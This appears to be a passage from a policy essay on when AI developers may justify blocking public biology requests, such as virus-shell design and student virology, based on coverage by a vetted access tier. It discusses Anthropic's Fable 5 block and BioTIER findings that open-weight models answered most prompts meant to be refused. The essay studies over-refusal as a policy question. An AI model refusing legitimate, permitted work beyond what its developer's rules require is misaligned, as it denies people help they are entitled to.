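| Category and situation | Coverage needed | Coverage reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shells, new tier | 51% | 24% | Leave open |
| Virus shells, more universities | 51% | 58% | Tighten |
| Virus shells, better open-weight models | 81% | 58% | Loosen |
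| Student virology, full vetting only | No share is enough | 0% | Leave open |
| Student virology, email check | 64% | 50% | Leave open |
| Student virology, wider email check | 64% | 70% | Tighten |

The last row shows that a leaky check can sometimes justify a restriction that careful vetting can't, because students will use it. But 3,000 units is probably too high for material that textbooks cover. If the block averted only 500 units, it would avert 350 with the email check in place, while the burden of checking every student would be 500. The developer should then leave the category open regardless of coverage.

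### Objections to the rule

Coverage is hard to measure, and a block can distort the measurement. Suppose a tier serves 300 of 1,000 legitimate requests, or 30%. If the people making 500 of the unserved requests stop asking, the tier appears to serve 300 of 500, or 60%, though it has helped no one new. The developer should therefore measure demand before it tightens public limits and use that figure as the baseline. For subjects that Fable already blocks, Anthropic could count the requests it passes to the fallback, but it would miss people who have left. An outside auditor would also have to check that the company hadn't drawn the category's boundaries to make coverage look high.

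The estimate of harm is even less certain. If the harm averted in the virus-shell example could range from 3,000 to 9,000 units, the coverage needed could range from 81% to 21%. The rule can't remove that uncertainty, but it would make the developer commit to a figure that others could challenge.

Defenders might also object that a developer may need to restrict the public before the vetted tier fills up. If a new model raised the harm at stake in virus-shell design to 12,000 units, the developer should refuse everyone immediately, and the rule allows that. The decision is harder when a developer suspects such a jump but hasn't finished testing. It could then impose a temporary block, lasting perhaps 90 days, and renew it only if the tier had reached the required coverage or outside reviewers accepted the evidence of danger.

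Under that provision, Anthropic could still have launched Fable 5 with its broad block on 9 June. The block would have expired on 7 September, within days of the announcement that the first life scientists had enrolled, when coverage was presumably close to zero. To keep professional biology closed, Anthropic would have had to persuade reviewers that the danger justified refusing scientists even without a working vetted tier.

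The provision for open-weight models could also be abused to lift too many blocks. In BioTIER's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. If an open-weight model counted as having caught up whenever it answered a prompt, developers would have to lift nearly every block at once, so experts would also have to compare the quality of the answers.

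BioTIER also calls for developers to adopt a common minimum standard, so that attackers can't just switch to the most permissive model. A developer that loosened its limits whenever a rival did would undermine that standard. The rule is still compatible with a common standard, because one developer's block prevents more harm when others block the same thing, which lowers the coverage the block needs. But a standard can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
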